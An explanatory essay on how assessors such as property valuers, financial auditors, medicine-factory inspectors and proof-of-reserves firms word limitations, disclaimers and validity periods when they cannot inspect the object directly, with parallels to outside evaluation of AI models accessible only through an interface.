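# Validity periods and disclaimers in third-party audits of things that cannot be directly inspected

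## What does an assessor vouch for when the object cannot be examined?

In a third-party audit, an independent person or organisation (the assessor) examines something that another party (the auditee) made, owns, runs or claims, and reports on it to people who must decide whether to trust it. Accountants do this for company reports and surveyors for buildings, and a small number of specialist groups now do it for artificial intelligence. Often the assessor cannot examine the object directly but has to report anyway. Established professions handle this with statements that limit what the report concludes and dates that limit how long anyone may rely on it.

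Suppose a bank is considering a loan against a flat and needs to know by tomorrow what it would sell for. The valuer does not visit. She looks up the floor area in an old sale record, finds what similar flats nearby have fetched, and values the flat at £300,000. Surveyors call this a "desk-top" valuation. *Desktop valuation* (2025), a guidance page from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), classes it as a restricted service. The valuer must discuss the client's needs before reporting and record the limits on inspection in the terms of engagement.

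Suppose the object is an AI model, a program that answers written requests. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions) that it learned in training. Many developers keep the weights private and let outsiders use the model only through an interface, where customers send text over the internet and receive replies from a model running on the developer's computers. The developer claims that the model refuses to help anyone write malicious software. An outside evaluator with an ordinary customer account sends a thousand requests for such help and counts the refusals. He never sees the weights, the training data or any filters the developer has placed between model and customer. Such limited access is common. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

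The valuer and the evaluator can vouch only for their conclusions about the object, and those conclusions are no more reliable than what they are based on.

### The parts of an assessment

The most general description of those parts comes from accounting. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is the Malaysian edition of an international standard for assurance, meaning independent work that gives readers more confidence in information. It covers sustainability reports, value for money, compliance with a law, and almost anything else except past financial figures.

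An assessment starts from a claim. Sometimes the auditee supplies it, as the developer did, and sometimes the assessor produces it, as the valuer did with her figure. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, similarly distinguishes AI evaluations that check whether a system performs as its developer claims from those that judge it by criteria independent of the developer's claims. Checking a claim lends itself to a yes-or-no finding, and American consumer protection law already offers remedies against false claims. The weakness is that the auditee picks the claim. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition says that an accountant who reports on only some of a company's sustainability programmes may need to consider whether the company is leaving out bigger programmes with worse results. A developer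 makes the same sort of selection when it invites tests on malicious software but keeps quiet about biological weapons.

The assessor also needs criteria, the written requirements or reference values against which to judge the object. The accountants' standard uses customer satisfaction to show why. One company might measure it by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, another by repeat purchases in the three months after the first, and the two measures will give different results for the same customers. Similarly, the AI evaluator must decide before counting refusals whether to include a response that opens with a refusal and then supplies half the code. For the flat, the criterion is the definition of market value in RICS's model terms of engagement, which is roughly the price between a willing buyer and a willing seller who both act knowledgeably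 and without compulsion, after proper marketing.

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition ranks evidence the assessor obtains directly above evidence she obtains by inference, outside sources above the auditee, and documents above later recollection, with important exceptions to each. More evidence may not make up for poor quality. An evaluator learns little about what happens in Korean from a thousand requests in English, and ten thousand more would not help much. The auditee's written assurances are necessary evidence but never enough on their own.

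An assessor can give a conclusion with either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, she does enough work to give a positive opinion, for example that a company has complied with a law in all material respects. For limited assurance, she does less work and reports only that nothing has come to her attention to suggest that the company has not complied. Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, because most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Limited assurance means very little unless the reader knows how thoroughly the assessor looked, so limited assurance reports ordinarily summarize the work in more detail. Both kinds of conclusion have an as-of date, which is the date to which the conclusion applies.

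Finally, there are the people who rely on the report. *Three party relationship*, published by ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, names the typical parties as the responsible party (the auditee), the users and the practitioner (the assessor). The responsible party and the users can belong to the same organisation. ICAEW's *The five elements* describes assurance over a company's own operations, where management is responsible for the operations and the board is responsible for the company. In other cases, the assessor may not know who will read the report. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition then allows the assessor to count only major stakeholders with significant common interests as the intended users. The bank knows that nobody visited the flat because it agreed to that, but someone who finds the valuation a year later will know only if the report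 says so.

### Why direct inspection fails

Sometimes the assessor cannot reach the object because pipes run inside walls, goods sit in a warehouse on another continent, a fire has destroyed the invoices, or the process she wanted to watch finished before anyone hired her. This need not be anyone's fault, and she can often get evidence another way. Under the standard in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition, an assessor may use the work of another practitioner at a remote site, and if she cannot perform one procedure but gets enough evidence from a different one, there is no limitation. The desk-top valuation roughly belongs here too, although the valuer could have visited. The client wanted the figure quickly and so, in effect, chose a remote valuation.

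Sometimes the owner refuses to allow an examination. This can be reasonable, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can run a copy of it, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many details bearing on safety and security are legitimately confidential. But unlike a fire, a refusal is a choice, and the auditee usually knows what it is withholding. Accountants therefore count a refusal to provide a requested statement as evidence in its own right. It is hard to tell how much a refusal proves, since a developer might refuse either to protect trade secrets or to hide a bad result.

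Sometimes nobody can observe the attribute in question, however good the access. A valuer who walks through every room of a house sees damp and a new kitchen, and infers the price from what other buyers have paid. Safety and security also have to be inferred, because they concern what would happen in circumstances that mostly have not arisen. Even if the developer handed over the weights, the evaluator would still have to work out how the model responds to requests that nobody has tried. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition lists what can cause a gap in the evidence: circumstances outside the parties' control, the nature or timing of the work, and restrictions that the parties impose. The list does not include attributes that cannot be observed. The closest match is a separate category, "inherent limitations", and the assessor describes these limitations in the report where they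 are significant.

The remedy depends on why the object cannot be examined. An assessor can use a substitute procedure if the object is too far away, or seek permission if access has been refused, but can only infer an unobservable attribute, well or badly. An AI evaluator with access only to a model's interface faces both a refusal and an unobservable attribute, and may easily blame the private weights for uncertainty that would remain if they were released.

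### Three kinds of disclaimer

The word "disclaimer" covers several statements that do quite different work. The specimens below are inventions, all for the same flat.

In a limitation statement, the assessor sets out what she did not examine, or examined only indirectly, and how that affects the conclusion:

> The valuer did not enter the flat and took its floor area from a 2019 sale record, so the valuation would be lower if the true area were smaller.

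Without the second half of that sentence, the reader would know that there is a gap but not in which direction it could skew the conclusion. Assessors usually fill the gap with an assumption, something they take as true without verifying it. The RICS model terms consistently pair each gap with an assumption. For instance, a valuer who looks at a building only from the kerb also declares that she will assume it is in generally satisfactory repair unless she finds evidence to the contrary.

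A liability disclaimer concerns the assessor's responsibility to those who rely on the report:

> The valuer accepts no responsibility for this report to anyone except the bank named on the first page.

This sentence has nothing to do with the flat, and it could stand unchanged even if the valuer had spent a week inspecting the building with a damp meter. The RICS model terms have separate headings for the extent and limits of the valuer's work, restrictions on use and distribution, and limits on liability. The sample wording under the liability heading caps the valuer's liability at a fixed sum or a percentage of the valuation. Whether such wording is legally effective depends on the circumstances of each case and the jurisdiction, according to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition, which adds that leaving a restriction out does not in itself show that the assessor owes anyone a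 duty.

A disclaimer of opinion is a formal refusal to conclude, because the evidence is insufficient:

> The valuer could obtain neither entry to the flat nor reliable records of its size, and therefore gives no opinion of its value.

A "disclaimer of conclusion" under ISAE 3000 contains no finding, good or bad. The model wording in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition ends with "Accordingly, we do not express a conclusion on that statement." It is a mistake to read such a report as approval with caveats, though that is roughly the right way to read a limitation statement.

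A single sentence can both describe the evidence and limit liability, as in "We relied on the owner's floor plan and accept no liability for errors in it." Readers who usually skip legal boilerplate may well skip the information about evidence too.

### As-of dates and validity periods

Valuers call the as-of date the valuation date. Designing Buildings' *Valuation date* quotes the 2022 edition of the surveyors' global standards, which defines it as the "date on which the opinion of value applies". If the value of that type of asset can change materially within a day, the valuer should also give the time. The date need not be the day anyone did the work. The RICS model terms allow the date of inspection or of the report, but some purposes call for another, such as a date of death or the end of a financial year.

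Under the rules in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition, the report's own date can be no earlier than the day the assessor has the evidence for her conclusion. The date shows readers that she has considered events up to then. She has no duty to keep looking afterwards, but she must respond if she learns of a fact that might have led her to amend the report had she known it by that date.

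A validity period, unlike an as-of date, is the time during which people may rely on the report without new work. Suppose a valuer estimates that a flat is worth £300,000 as of 1 March, and the bank's own rule lets it lend on a valuation for three months. If prices drop in April, £300,000 is still a fair estimate for 1 March, but the bank was wrong to assume that the flat would be worth about as much in May. A validity period therefore adds a forecast to the finding, or at least a decision to tolerate some change in value, and the person who makes that decision need not be the assessor. A valuation for inheritance tax as of the date of death arguably needs no validity period, since only the value on that day matters.

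When accountants report on a process, their conclusion ordinarily covers only the period of the engagement, not whether the process will keep working. For a report on a company's internal controls, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition suggests a warning that past effectiveness is not relevant to future periods, because conditions may change and compliance may decline.

A calendar date does not identify which version of an AI model was assessed. Developers save successive versions of the weights, called checkpoints, and can put a new one behind the same interface and product name. They can also change the filters and other software around the model without touching the weights. The evaluator's refusal count therefore needs a checkpoint as well as a date, if the developer will disclose one. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading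 in some respects within days or weeks. They want audit findings to carry explicit validity conditions and to lapse automatically when key assumptions stop holding. For the same purpose, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators in *Audit Cards* to report "obsolescence criteria", such as substantial further training, altered system components or a new deployment context. Each of these is a material change, one large enough to end reliance on the earlier conclusion. Such conditions track changes to the model more closely than an expiry date does, but somebody has to notice when such a change occurs, and a customer who sees only the interface may be unable to tell.

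## How do valuers and surveyors report on a building they did not see?

If the valuer who valued the flat at £300,000 from her desk is a RICS member, she was working under the Red Book. The current edition, RICS's *Red Book Global Standards incorporating IVS* (2024), took effect on 31 January 2025. It allows her to value a building she has never seen, but she must agree with the client that she will not inspect it, judge whether her information is reliable enough, and tell readers what she assumed.

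### Agreeing the restriction

RICS expects a valuer to consider whether a restriction is reasonable for the valuation's purpose before she records it in the terms of engagement. A quick figure from old records may be enough for an owner who is just starting to think about selling, but a bank about to lend most of the price needs more. She can also accept the work on conditions, such as the client agreeing not to publish the valuation or show it to anyone else.

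When a valuer agrees to value a building for a bank without seeing it, she must warn the bank that her report will mention the restrictions, the resulting assumptions and the effect on accuracy. The bank then knows the figure will be less accurate while it can still ask for a visit.

Some clients want less than a desktop valuation and ask only for the output of an automated valuation model, which is software that estimates a price from data. If a member applies her own professional judgement to that output, RICS treats the result as a written valuation, and the Red Book applies to it.

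A valuer who thinks she cannot provide a valuation even on a restricted basis must decline the job. RICS's marked-up comparison of the 2022 and 2025 editions of the Red Book shows that "should" became "must" here, which makes the requirement mandatory. A parallel paragraph on inspections still has "should", which looks like an oversight.

RICS also warns valuers that choosing to skip a visit "may introduce an unacceptable degree of risk". *Due diligence urged to underpin reliable valuation* (Jackson, 2024), written by a RICS employee, explains why RICS generally considers it poor practice. A valuer who visits can see damage, judge the neighbourhood, notice features that photographs miss and check what the client has told her. These are good reasons to expect errors in desktop valuations, but Jackson gives no figures for their size. A valuer who skips the visit must record her reasons in the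 file. RICS may ask to see them after a complaint, or at the regulatory review that every registered valuer faces at least once in a career.

RICS's *Impact of COVID-19 on valuation* (2021), guidance that RICS now marks as no longer current, argued that a valuer who stayed away because of COVID-19 had usually not done so "voluntarily", so her valuation could still comply fully with the Red Book. The guidance gave government restrictions and occupants who refused entry as examples of the same difficulty. Treating them alike is probably fair when judging compliance, since the valuer is not to blame in either case. But a refusal, unlike a lockdown, may mean that the occupant is hiding something. Full compliance also doesn't make the valuation more accurate, because the valuer misses the same damp whatever her reason for staying away.

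The 2021 guidance also listed levels of inspection between a full visit and none: an internal visit with some rooms closed off, a drive past, or another kind of external inspection. Some valuers reported a figure straight away and made it subject to a later inspection. RICS accepted this only where the client agreed and the purpose of the valuation allowed it.

### Judging the information

A desktop valuer can draw on many sources. A lockdown-era blog post by the valuation firm Allsop, *Can a property valuation be Red Book compliant in these uncertain times?*, mentions earlier valuations, building surveys, floor plans, tenancy schedules, street-level photographs, virtual tours and drone footage. Allsop's valuers also talk to people who have been inside, such as owners and letting agents. The valuers cannot advise on structural soundness, or on invasive plants such as Japanese knotweed, unless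 an earlier report noted a problem.

Under the RICS Red Book, a valuer must agree with the client which information she will rely on, where it comes from and how far she will verify it. She must take reasonable steps to verify it. If she doubts something that materially affects the value, she must investigate or find corroboration, and she should not use information whose reliability she cannot support.

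Suppose similar flats sell for £5,000 per square metre. The 2019 sale record gives the flat's area as 60 square metres, which makes it worth £300,000. The owner then sends a floor plan showing 66 square metres, which would make it worth £330,000. On a visit, the valuer could measure the flat with a laser in ten minutes. At her desk, she needs a third source, perhaps the plans from an old planning application. If she finds none, she can use the smaller figure and say so, but she should not accept the owner's figure without confirmation.

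RICS provides a model report instructing valuers to state their actual sources, how far they checked them and how reliable they consider them. In the sample wording, the valuer also assumes that the information is correct "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". This is sensible when the valuer has walked round the building, because a visit could reveal such evidence. It protects the reader much less when the valuer has seen only documents, especially if the owner chose them.

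### Assumptions and special assumptions

Valuers fill gaps in their evidence with ordinary assumptions, such as that a flat's wiring is sound. RICS distinguishes these from special assumptions, which either differ from the facts on the valuation date or are ones a typical buyer or seller would not make on that date. If a tenant lives in the flat and the bank asks what it would be worth empty, the valuer answers on the special assumption that the tenant has gone.

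Clients often have good reason to ask for a valuation that assumes something false about a building. A lender financing a half-built house wants to know what the finished house would be worth, and the owner of a fire-damaged shop may want to know what it would be worth once repaired. The valuer must agree these special assumptions with the client in writing before she issues the report, and she may make only those that are realistic, relevant and valid in the circumstances. If the client insists on one that she considers unrealistic, she should turn the work down.

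An ordinary assumption can become a special assumption without any change in the building. If a valuer agrees to assume that a roof is sound, then visits and finds it sagging, she must discuss a revised approach with the client. If she still assumes a sound roof, that becomes a special assumption. In a desktop valuation, she would not have seen the roof, so the same false assumption would have remained an ordinary one.

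The absence of special assumptions from a report is therefore weak evidence that the building is in good order, since the valuer may not have looked for problems.

RICS has stricter rules for valuers who rely on an earlier inspection. Clients such as investment funds want regular updates, and inspecting the same warehouse every time would be wasteful. The valuer may revalue a property without going back if she or her firm has inspected it before and the client confirms that neither the building nor the area has materially changed. The terms of engagement must state this assumption. She must also ask about changes that a visit would not reveal, such as new lease terms or planning consents.

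A valuer must inspect the property if the client reports a material change to it, or if the valuer has good reason to believe there has been one. The valuer may proceed without a visit only if the client confirms in writing that it needs the valuation solely for internal management, will not disclose it to third parties and accepts the risk. The report must then state this and say that nobody may publish it. Otherwise, the time between visits is mostly up to the valuer.

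These rules seem well designed, but they depend heavily on what the client discloses. An owner who wants a high valuation has little reason to mention that the roof has started to leak, and the valuer may not hear of it from anyone else.

### Standard default values

The valuer and her client negotiate their assumptions for each job. A profession could instead decide in advance what every assessor must enter when something is out of sight. For example, an assessor rating the flat's energy needs for an energy certificate may be unable to see whether there is insulation inside the walls. The rules might require her to look up the building's age and enter the value typical of that period.

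The rule's main advantage is consistency. Two assessors who follow it will enter the same value for the same wall, and neither can favour a client with a generous guess. But their agreement shows only that both dated the building correctly. If 70 of every 100 buildings from that period have no wall insulation, and the rule is therefore to enter "uninsulated", both assessors will understate the insulation in the other 30.

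The default also affects who has a reason to correct it. The owner of an insulated flat that is assumed to be uninsulated can improve her rating by finding the installer's invoice. But if the default were "insulated", owners of uninsulated flats would gain by keeping quiet, and most of the remaining errors would make ratings too high. A pessimistic default therefore tends to encourage owners to produce evidence, but it is unfair to those who have lost the paperwork.

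RICS's sample wording for valuers assumes that a building is in generally satisfactory repair. This is close to an optimistic default, and it would favor the seller of a building with a defect such as a cracked wall.

### Wording the limits

The valuer's report has to repeat the limits she agreed with the client at the start. Under the model report's instructions, she copies the agreed extent of investigation from the terms of engagement, then states what she actually did and found. If she worked from restricted information, she must describe the restriction in full. She should also date the inspection, the valuation and the report separately, so that the reader can see at once if one date is missing. RICS does not let her call the report itself a certificate, because that word implies a guarantee or a degree of certainty that is often inappropriate.

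Sometimes the valuer must also declare "material valuation uncertainty", meaning more uncertainty than readers would normally expect and accept. RICS's *Material valuation uncertainty* (2025) lists limited or restricted information as one of three common circumstances in which this can arise, the others being unusual assets and market disruption. The 2021 pandemic guidance left the decision to the valuer in each case, which suggests that the lack of a visit does not by itself require a declaration.

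The Australian Property Institute's *Disclaimer Clauses and Qualification Statements* (2023), also known as ANZPGP 201, gives the fullest advice on wording. It is a guidance paper shared with two professional bodies in New Zealand. It deals separately with third-party disclaimers, which disclaim liability to anyone other than the client and agreed users, and "qualifications", which include assumptions and limitation statements.

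A third-party disclaimer may name who can rely on the report and for what purpose, and deny responsibility to everyone else. The institute does not promise that such a disclaimer will work. Consumer law may prevent valuers from limiting their liability, and a court may strike out the disclaimer in some expert reports under corporations law, or find that including it was misleading. To be effective, the disclaimer must be noticed by third parties who read the report, so the institute wants it in a prominent place near the conclusions, never in small print at the foot of a page.

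The most important rule in the Australian and New Zealand guidance is that a qualification may warn readers that the conclusion depends on something unverified, but may not replace enquiries the valuer should reasonably have made. This is slightly at odds with RICS's model report, which lets a valuer state that she made no planning enquiries and assumed the current use is lawful, if the client has agreed to this. Under the Australian and New Zealand guidance, it would also matter whether she could reasonably have phoned the planning office.

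The two bodies also differ on how much to include. RICS strongly recommends that valuers deal with as many matters as possible, either by enquiry or by an agreed exclusion and an assumption. The Australian Property Institute wants valuers to tailor each qualification to the job, place it right next to the information it qualifies, and leave out irrelevant ones. RICS's approach makes the valuer less likely to forget something, but a reader going through assumptions about radon, mining and coastal erosion may not notice that the one about structural damage is the one that matters.

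The institute's sample clause on contaminated land shows what a useful qualification contains. The valuer says what she asked the environmental authority, what she saw on the surface, and that she did not test the soil. She states her assumption that the land is clean, recommends a specialist report before anyone relies on the valuation, and asks the client to come back to her if that report finds contamination. The reader then knows what to do next. A much shorter sample in the paper is mainly useful to the valuer, since it only reserves her right to change the valuation if contamination turns up.

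### What one false assumption can do

Suppose the valuer has found three similar flats nearby that sold for £295,000, £300,000 and £305,000. She assumes the flat she is valuing is in satisfactory repair and reports a value of £300,000. But the ground under the rear wall has sunk and the wall has cracked. A buyer who knew this would deduct £40,000 for repairs and £10,000 for the delay and risk, so the flat would sell for £250,000.

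| | Assuming the flat is sound | With the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Value | £300,000 | £250,000 |
| Bank's loan | £240,000 | £240,000 |
| Loan as a share of value | 80% | 96% |

If the borrower stops paying and the sale costs the bank £12,500, it recovers £237,500, which is £2,500 less than it lent. The narrow range of comparable prices did not indicate this risk. Thirty more sales would not have helped, because they would have shown her the price of sound flats, which she already knew.

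How bad this is depends on who relies on the report. Suppose that one in every fifty flats valued this way has similar damage and that the other forty-nine valuations are exactly right. The average overvaluation is then only £1,000, a third of one per cent of the reported price. A bank with thousands of such loans might reasonably accept that in exchange for quick, cheap valuations, but someone who buys a damaged flat for £300,000 loses £50,000. The bank could therefore take reassurance from a study that reported only the average error of desktop valuations, but the buyer would learn very little from it about their own risk.

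A visit would probably have revealed the crack, unless somebody had recently plastered over it. Even valuers who inspect a building do not claim to certify its structure. In the Australian Property Institute's sample wording for an inspected building, the valuer states that they are not a structural expert and have not looked at inaccessible parts. A valuer who visits can therefore make the assumption more safely, but still has to make it.

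Following the institute's advice, the desktop valuer might have put this directly beneath her figure:

> The valuer has not visited the flat or seen a structural survey, and assumes there is no structural damage. Any damage would reduce the value, probably by more than the cost of repair. The bank should obtain a survey before lending and send it to the valuer if it shows damage.

If the bank does so, she can give it values of £250,000 for the flat as it stands and £300,000 on the special assumption that a builder has repaired the wall.

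## What do auditors conclude when evidence is missing or refused?

A valuer who cannot see a wall may assume it is sound if the client agrees, but an accountant auditing a company's yearly accounts cannot replace missing evidence with an assumption. If she can't get enough evidence about the stock in a warehouse, she must work out how wrong the accounts could be as a result and change her audit opinion accordingly.

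Most countries take their rule for missing or refused evidence from *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, or ISA 705, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Some have proposed applying it to AI companies too. The IAASB's text dates from 2015, but regulators still maintain national editions, such as the FRC's *ISA (UK) 705* (2025) and IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026). The US counterpart is *AS 3105* (2017), from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies.

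### Material and pervasive errors

The auditor first looks for another way to get the evidence. If she finds one, her report does not have to mention a stock count that she missed, according to PCAOB's *AI 23*. But a desktop valuer must disclose that she did not visit, no matter how good her documents were.

If no other procedure works, the auditor asks whether an undetected error could be material, meaning big or important enough to affect readers' decisions, and then whether it could also be pervasive. The IAASB defines an error as pervasive if, in the auditor's judgment, it is not confined to particular items, could make up a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns disclosures fundamental to understanding them.

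| | Not material | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence is missing | Unmodified opinion | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |
| Evidence shows an error | Unmodified opinion | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |

In an unmodified opinion, the ordinary clean one, the auditor says that the accounts give a fair picture. In a qualified opinion, she says the same "except for" one matter. In an adverse opinion, she says that the accounts do not give a fair picture. The bottom row applies when auditors have their evidence and know that something is wrong. The PCAOB does not let them disclaim instead, so an auditor who has seen that the warehouse is empty cannot decline to give an opinion.

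Both boards reject "subject to" as too weak for a qualification. The PCAOB also rejects "except for the limitation on the scope of our audit", because the exception must concern the possible effect on the financial statements. If the auditor has not inspected a company's inventory, for example, investors need to know that the company may have overstated it, and the missing inspection matters only for that reason.

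### A warehouse nobody can enter

Suppose a company has assets of £100 million and debts of £40 million, which leaves net assets of £60 million. The auditor decides that an error of 5% of assets, or £5 million, would be material. Customs officers have sealed one of the company's warehouses, and she has no other evidence of what is inside, so at worst it is empty.

| Stock in the company's books | Share of assets | Share of net assets | Opinion |
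|---|---|---|---|
| £3 million | 3% | 5% | Unmodified |
| £12 million | 12% | 20% | Qualified |
| £60 million | 60% | 100% | Disclaimer |

In the second case, she might write:

> The auditor could not enter the sealed warehouse, where the company records £12 million of stock, or verify the stock by other means. Except for the possible effects of this matter, the accounts give a true and fair view.

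In the third case, an empty warehouse would wipe out the company's net worth, so a clean opinion on everything else would be of little use.

Two model reports from the IAASB cover an auditor who has no access to the managers or auditors of a business in which her client has invested. She qualifies her opinion when the investment is material but not pervasive, and disclaims an opinion when it makes up over 90% of the client's net assets. The IAASB sets no percentage at which a qualified opinion becomes a disclaimer.

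The auditor must therefore decide a lot herself, beginning with the 5%. If the company made a profit of £4 million this year, £3 million of missing stock would erase three quarters of it, and many readers would call that material. The PCAOB warns that materiality does not depend entirely on relative size, and gives the significance of stock to a manufacturer as an example.

She also has to judge how large the error could plausibly be. If reliable shipping records account for £8 million of the £12 million, only £4 million remains in doubt and she can give a clean opinion. But if she has already found an uncorrected overstatement of £2.5 million elsewhere, the £3 million warehouse could take the total past her threshold.

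The hardest judgement is probably whether an error is pervasive. If the warehouse held £30 million, half of the company's net assets, two careful auditors could reasonably disagree. The company's debts matter too. If it owed £90 million instead of £40 million, its net assets would be £10 million, and its solvency could depend on even the £12 million warehouse.

A gap in the evidence can undermine one conclusion but not another. An auditor appointed partway through a year has missed the opening stock count. The cost of the goods a company sold is its opening stock plus purchases minus closing stock, so if the books overstate opening stock by £2 million, they also overstate costs and understate profit by £2 million. The closing balance sheet can still be right. In a PCAOB model report for such a year, the auditor gives a clean opinion on the year-end balance sheet and no opinion on the year's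 profit or cash flows.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not add clean opinions on individual items. She writes that the company engaged her to audit the accounts, not that she has audited them, and gives her reasons for disclaiming. The PCAOB tells her not to list the procedures she did carry out, because the list might overshadow the disclaimer. She must still report any material errors she found.

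### When management refuses

Now suppose that customs officers have nothing to do with it and the company's own managers have locked the warehouse. If the auditor has already accepted the job and thinks the restriction will probably lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, the IAASB requires her to take these steps:

1. She asks the managers to remove the restriction.
2. If they refuse, she tells the board of directors, or whoever else oversees the managers, and looks for another way to get the evidence.
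3. If she finds none and the possible error is material but not pervasive, she qualifies her opinion.
4. If it could be pervasive, she withdraws from the audit where this is practicable and lawful. Otherwise, she disclaims an opinion.

Before withdrawing, an auditor must tell the board about any errors she has found that would have changed her opinion. She may also have to notify a regulator or the company's owners. Some auditors, including many in the public sector, cannot legally resign. An auditor who has nearly finished may complete as much of the audit as she can, disclaim an opinion, explain why and then leave. This serves shareholders better than a silent resignation because they get a report that describes the refusal.

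Under the international rule, the auditor still issues a qualified opinion if the client refuses access to the £12 million warehouse, as in the customs seal case. The PCAOB is stricter, and auditors under its rules should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client's restrictions significantly limit the audit.

The argument for treating refusals more harshly than other missing evidence is that managers with something to hide are more likely to refuse. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 companies have a serious shortfall of stock. Half of those 50 refuse entry to the auditor, as do 2% of the other 950. That makes 25 refusals from companies with a shortfall and 19 from the others, so a refusal raises the chance of a shortfall from 5% to 57%. If a flood closed warehouses at random, the chance of a shortfall at a closed warehouse's company would still be 5%.

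These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often honest companies refuse. If 20% of them refused, perhaps to protect trade secrets, there would be 190 honest refusals, and the chance that a company that refused had a shortfall would be only 12%. An auditor therefore needs some idea of how common honest refusals are in the industry before she can tell how suspicious to be. The IAASB leaves this to her and notes only that a restriction may affect her assessment of the risk of fraud and her willingness to continue.

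The US approach gives managers a stronger reason to grant the auditor access, but it can also leave readers without an opinion on the 88% of assets that the auditor could check.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

An audit of accounts aims for reasonable assurance. For other subjects, such as compliance with a law, the assessor and client can choose limited assurance instead. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) defines the two levels by the risk that the assessor will clear a statement that is materially wrong. She must reduce this risk to an acceptably low level for reasonable assurance, but may accept a greater risk for limited assurance, as long as her report still raises readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Limited assurance can therefore range from slightly useful to almost as good as reasonable assurance, and assessors can't ordinarily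 quantify it.

If a company publishes a statement of its stock, an assessor seeking reasonable assurance might count a large sample, test how the company records deliveries and get confirmation from outside suppliers. For limited assurance, she might question the manager, compare quarterly totals with last year's and ask about anything odd. Her conclusions would read roughly as follows:

| Result | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
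|---|---|---|
| No material error found | "In our opinion, the statement is accurate in all material respects." | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially wrong." |
| Pervasive gap in the evidence | "We do not express a conclusion." | "We do not express a conclusion." |

As the bottom row shows, an assessor giving limited assurance plans to do less work from the start. She cannot switch to it because she failed to get her evidence. If she cannot complete even that work, she must qualify or disclaim her conclusion, or withdraw.

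An assessor can truthfully use the limited wording after very different amounts of work. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 pallets in a warehouse are empty. If she opens 20 at random, she has about a two in three chance of finding no empty ones. If she opens 200, the chance falls below 2%. In either case, if she found none, she could write that nothing had come to her attention. She also has to summarize her work and state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance would have been, but the statement helps only readers who notice it.

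An assessor can also give separate conclusions at different levels of assurance, such as reasonable assurance on the quantity of stock and limited assurance on its condition. A newer standard is replacing ISAE 3000 for sustainability reporting, one of its main uses, as FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard* explains.

### Medicine factories assessed by video

Authorities in EU countries inspect medicine factories and certify those that follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines to a consistent quality. In 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic stopped many of these inspections. By June, European authorities had already allowed for "distant assessments" of factories (Mezher, 2020, *EMA issues guidance on remote GCP inspections*).

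Under the EU's pandemic guidance, quoted in ECA Academy's *Remote Release and Remote Audits*, an authority could grant a new factory a certificate after a distant assessment, but "it should be indicated" that it had done so, and inspectors should visit when circumstances permitted. Existing certificates could be extended to the end of 2021. ECA Academy's *Distant Assessment* adds that the European Medicines Agency did not publish detailed guidance on remote assessment until that November.

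Distant assessments have outlasted the pandemic. EMA's *Guidance related to GMP/GDP and PMF distant assessments* (version 4, 13 June 2024) allows them even when inspectors can travel, if the site has a good record and limited activities. A laboratory that performs only a few kinds of analysis might qualify. Complex sites, such as those making sterile products, may need a distant assessment in a crisis, when there is no other way to supervise them.

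The inspectors interview staff by video, read documents on a shared server and watch production through smart glasses or mobile cameras. If the result is positive, they issue a GMP certificate, and its "Type of Inspection" should indicate a distant assessment. If they also make a limited visit, the certificate records an on-site inspection, with a remark that part of the work was remote. The full report should make clear whether and how they assessed the physical aspects of the factory.

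In an accountant's terms, this is an unmodified conclusion with a label that shows how the inspectors reached it. A hospital buying the medicine learns less from the label than it would from a limitation statement, because the label does not identify the faults a remote inspector is likely to miss. These may be faults in places the camera was never pointed, since a factory employee usually holds it.

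The EMA addresses the remaining doubt mainly by requiring more inspection. It advises against two distant assessments in a row and accepts a distant assessment as a reason to bring the next visit forward. If inspectors find a critical deficiency at a new site, the application stays on hold until they can visit. This seems a better safeguard than the label alone, because it doesn't depend on the buyer knowing what the label means.

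### Proof of reserves at crypto exchanges

Crypto exchanges hold digital coins for their customers. After the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 amid allegations that it had misused billions of dollars of customers' money, several competitors tried to reassure their own customers with "proof of reserves" reports. Blockworks, a crypto news site, lists Kraken, BitMEX and Gate.io among them. Typically, an outside firm confirmed how many coins the exchange held at a given moment.

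On 8 March 2023, staff at the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, warned investors about proof of reserve reports. *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023) says these reports are not audits and provide no "meaningful assurance". It is not a rule or statement of the board itself. The firms' procedures probably did not cover what a crypto exchange owed or whether it had borrowed the coins, and a report could not show whether the exchange lent or spent the coins the next day.

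Some of the reports gave neither reasonable nor limited assurance. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the exchange's managers choose what the outside firm will check, and the firm reports only what it found, without saying whether the checks were sufficient. The managers can also decide whether to publish the result. A reader could easily mistake such a report for a clean opinion, although the firm has expressed no opinion.

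Suppose an exchange owes its customers 100,000 coins but has only 70,000. It borrows 30,000 on Monday, an outside firm counts 100,000 on Tuesday, and the exchange returns the loan on Wednesday. The firm's report is accurate for Tuesday, but by Wednesday the exchange is again 30,000 coins short of what it owes.

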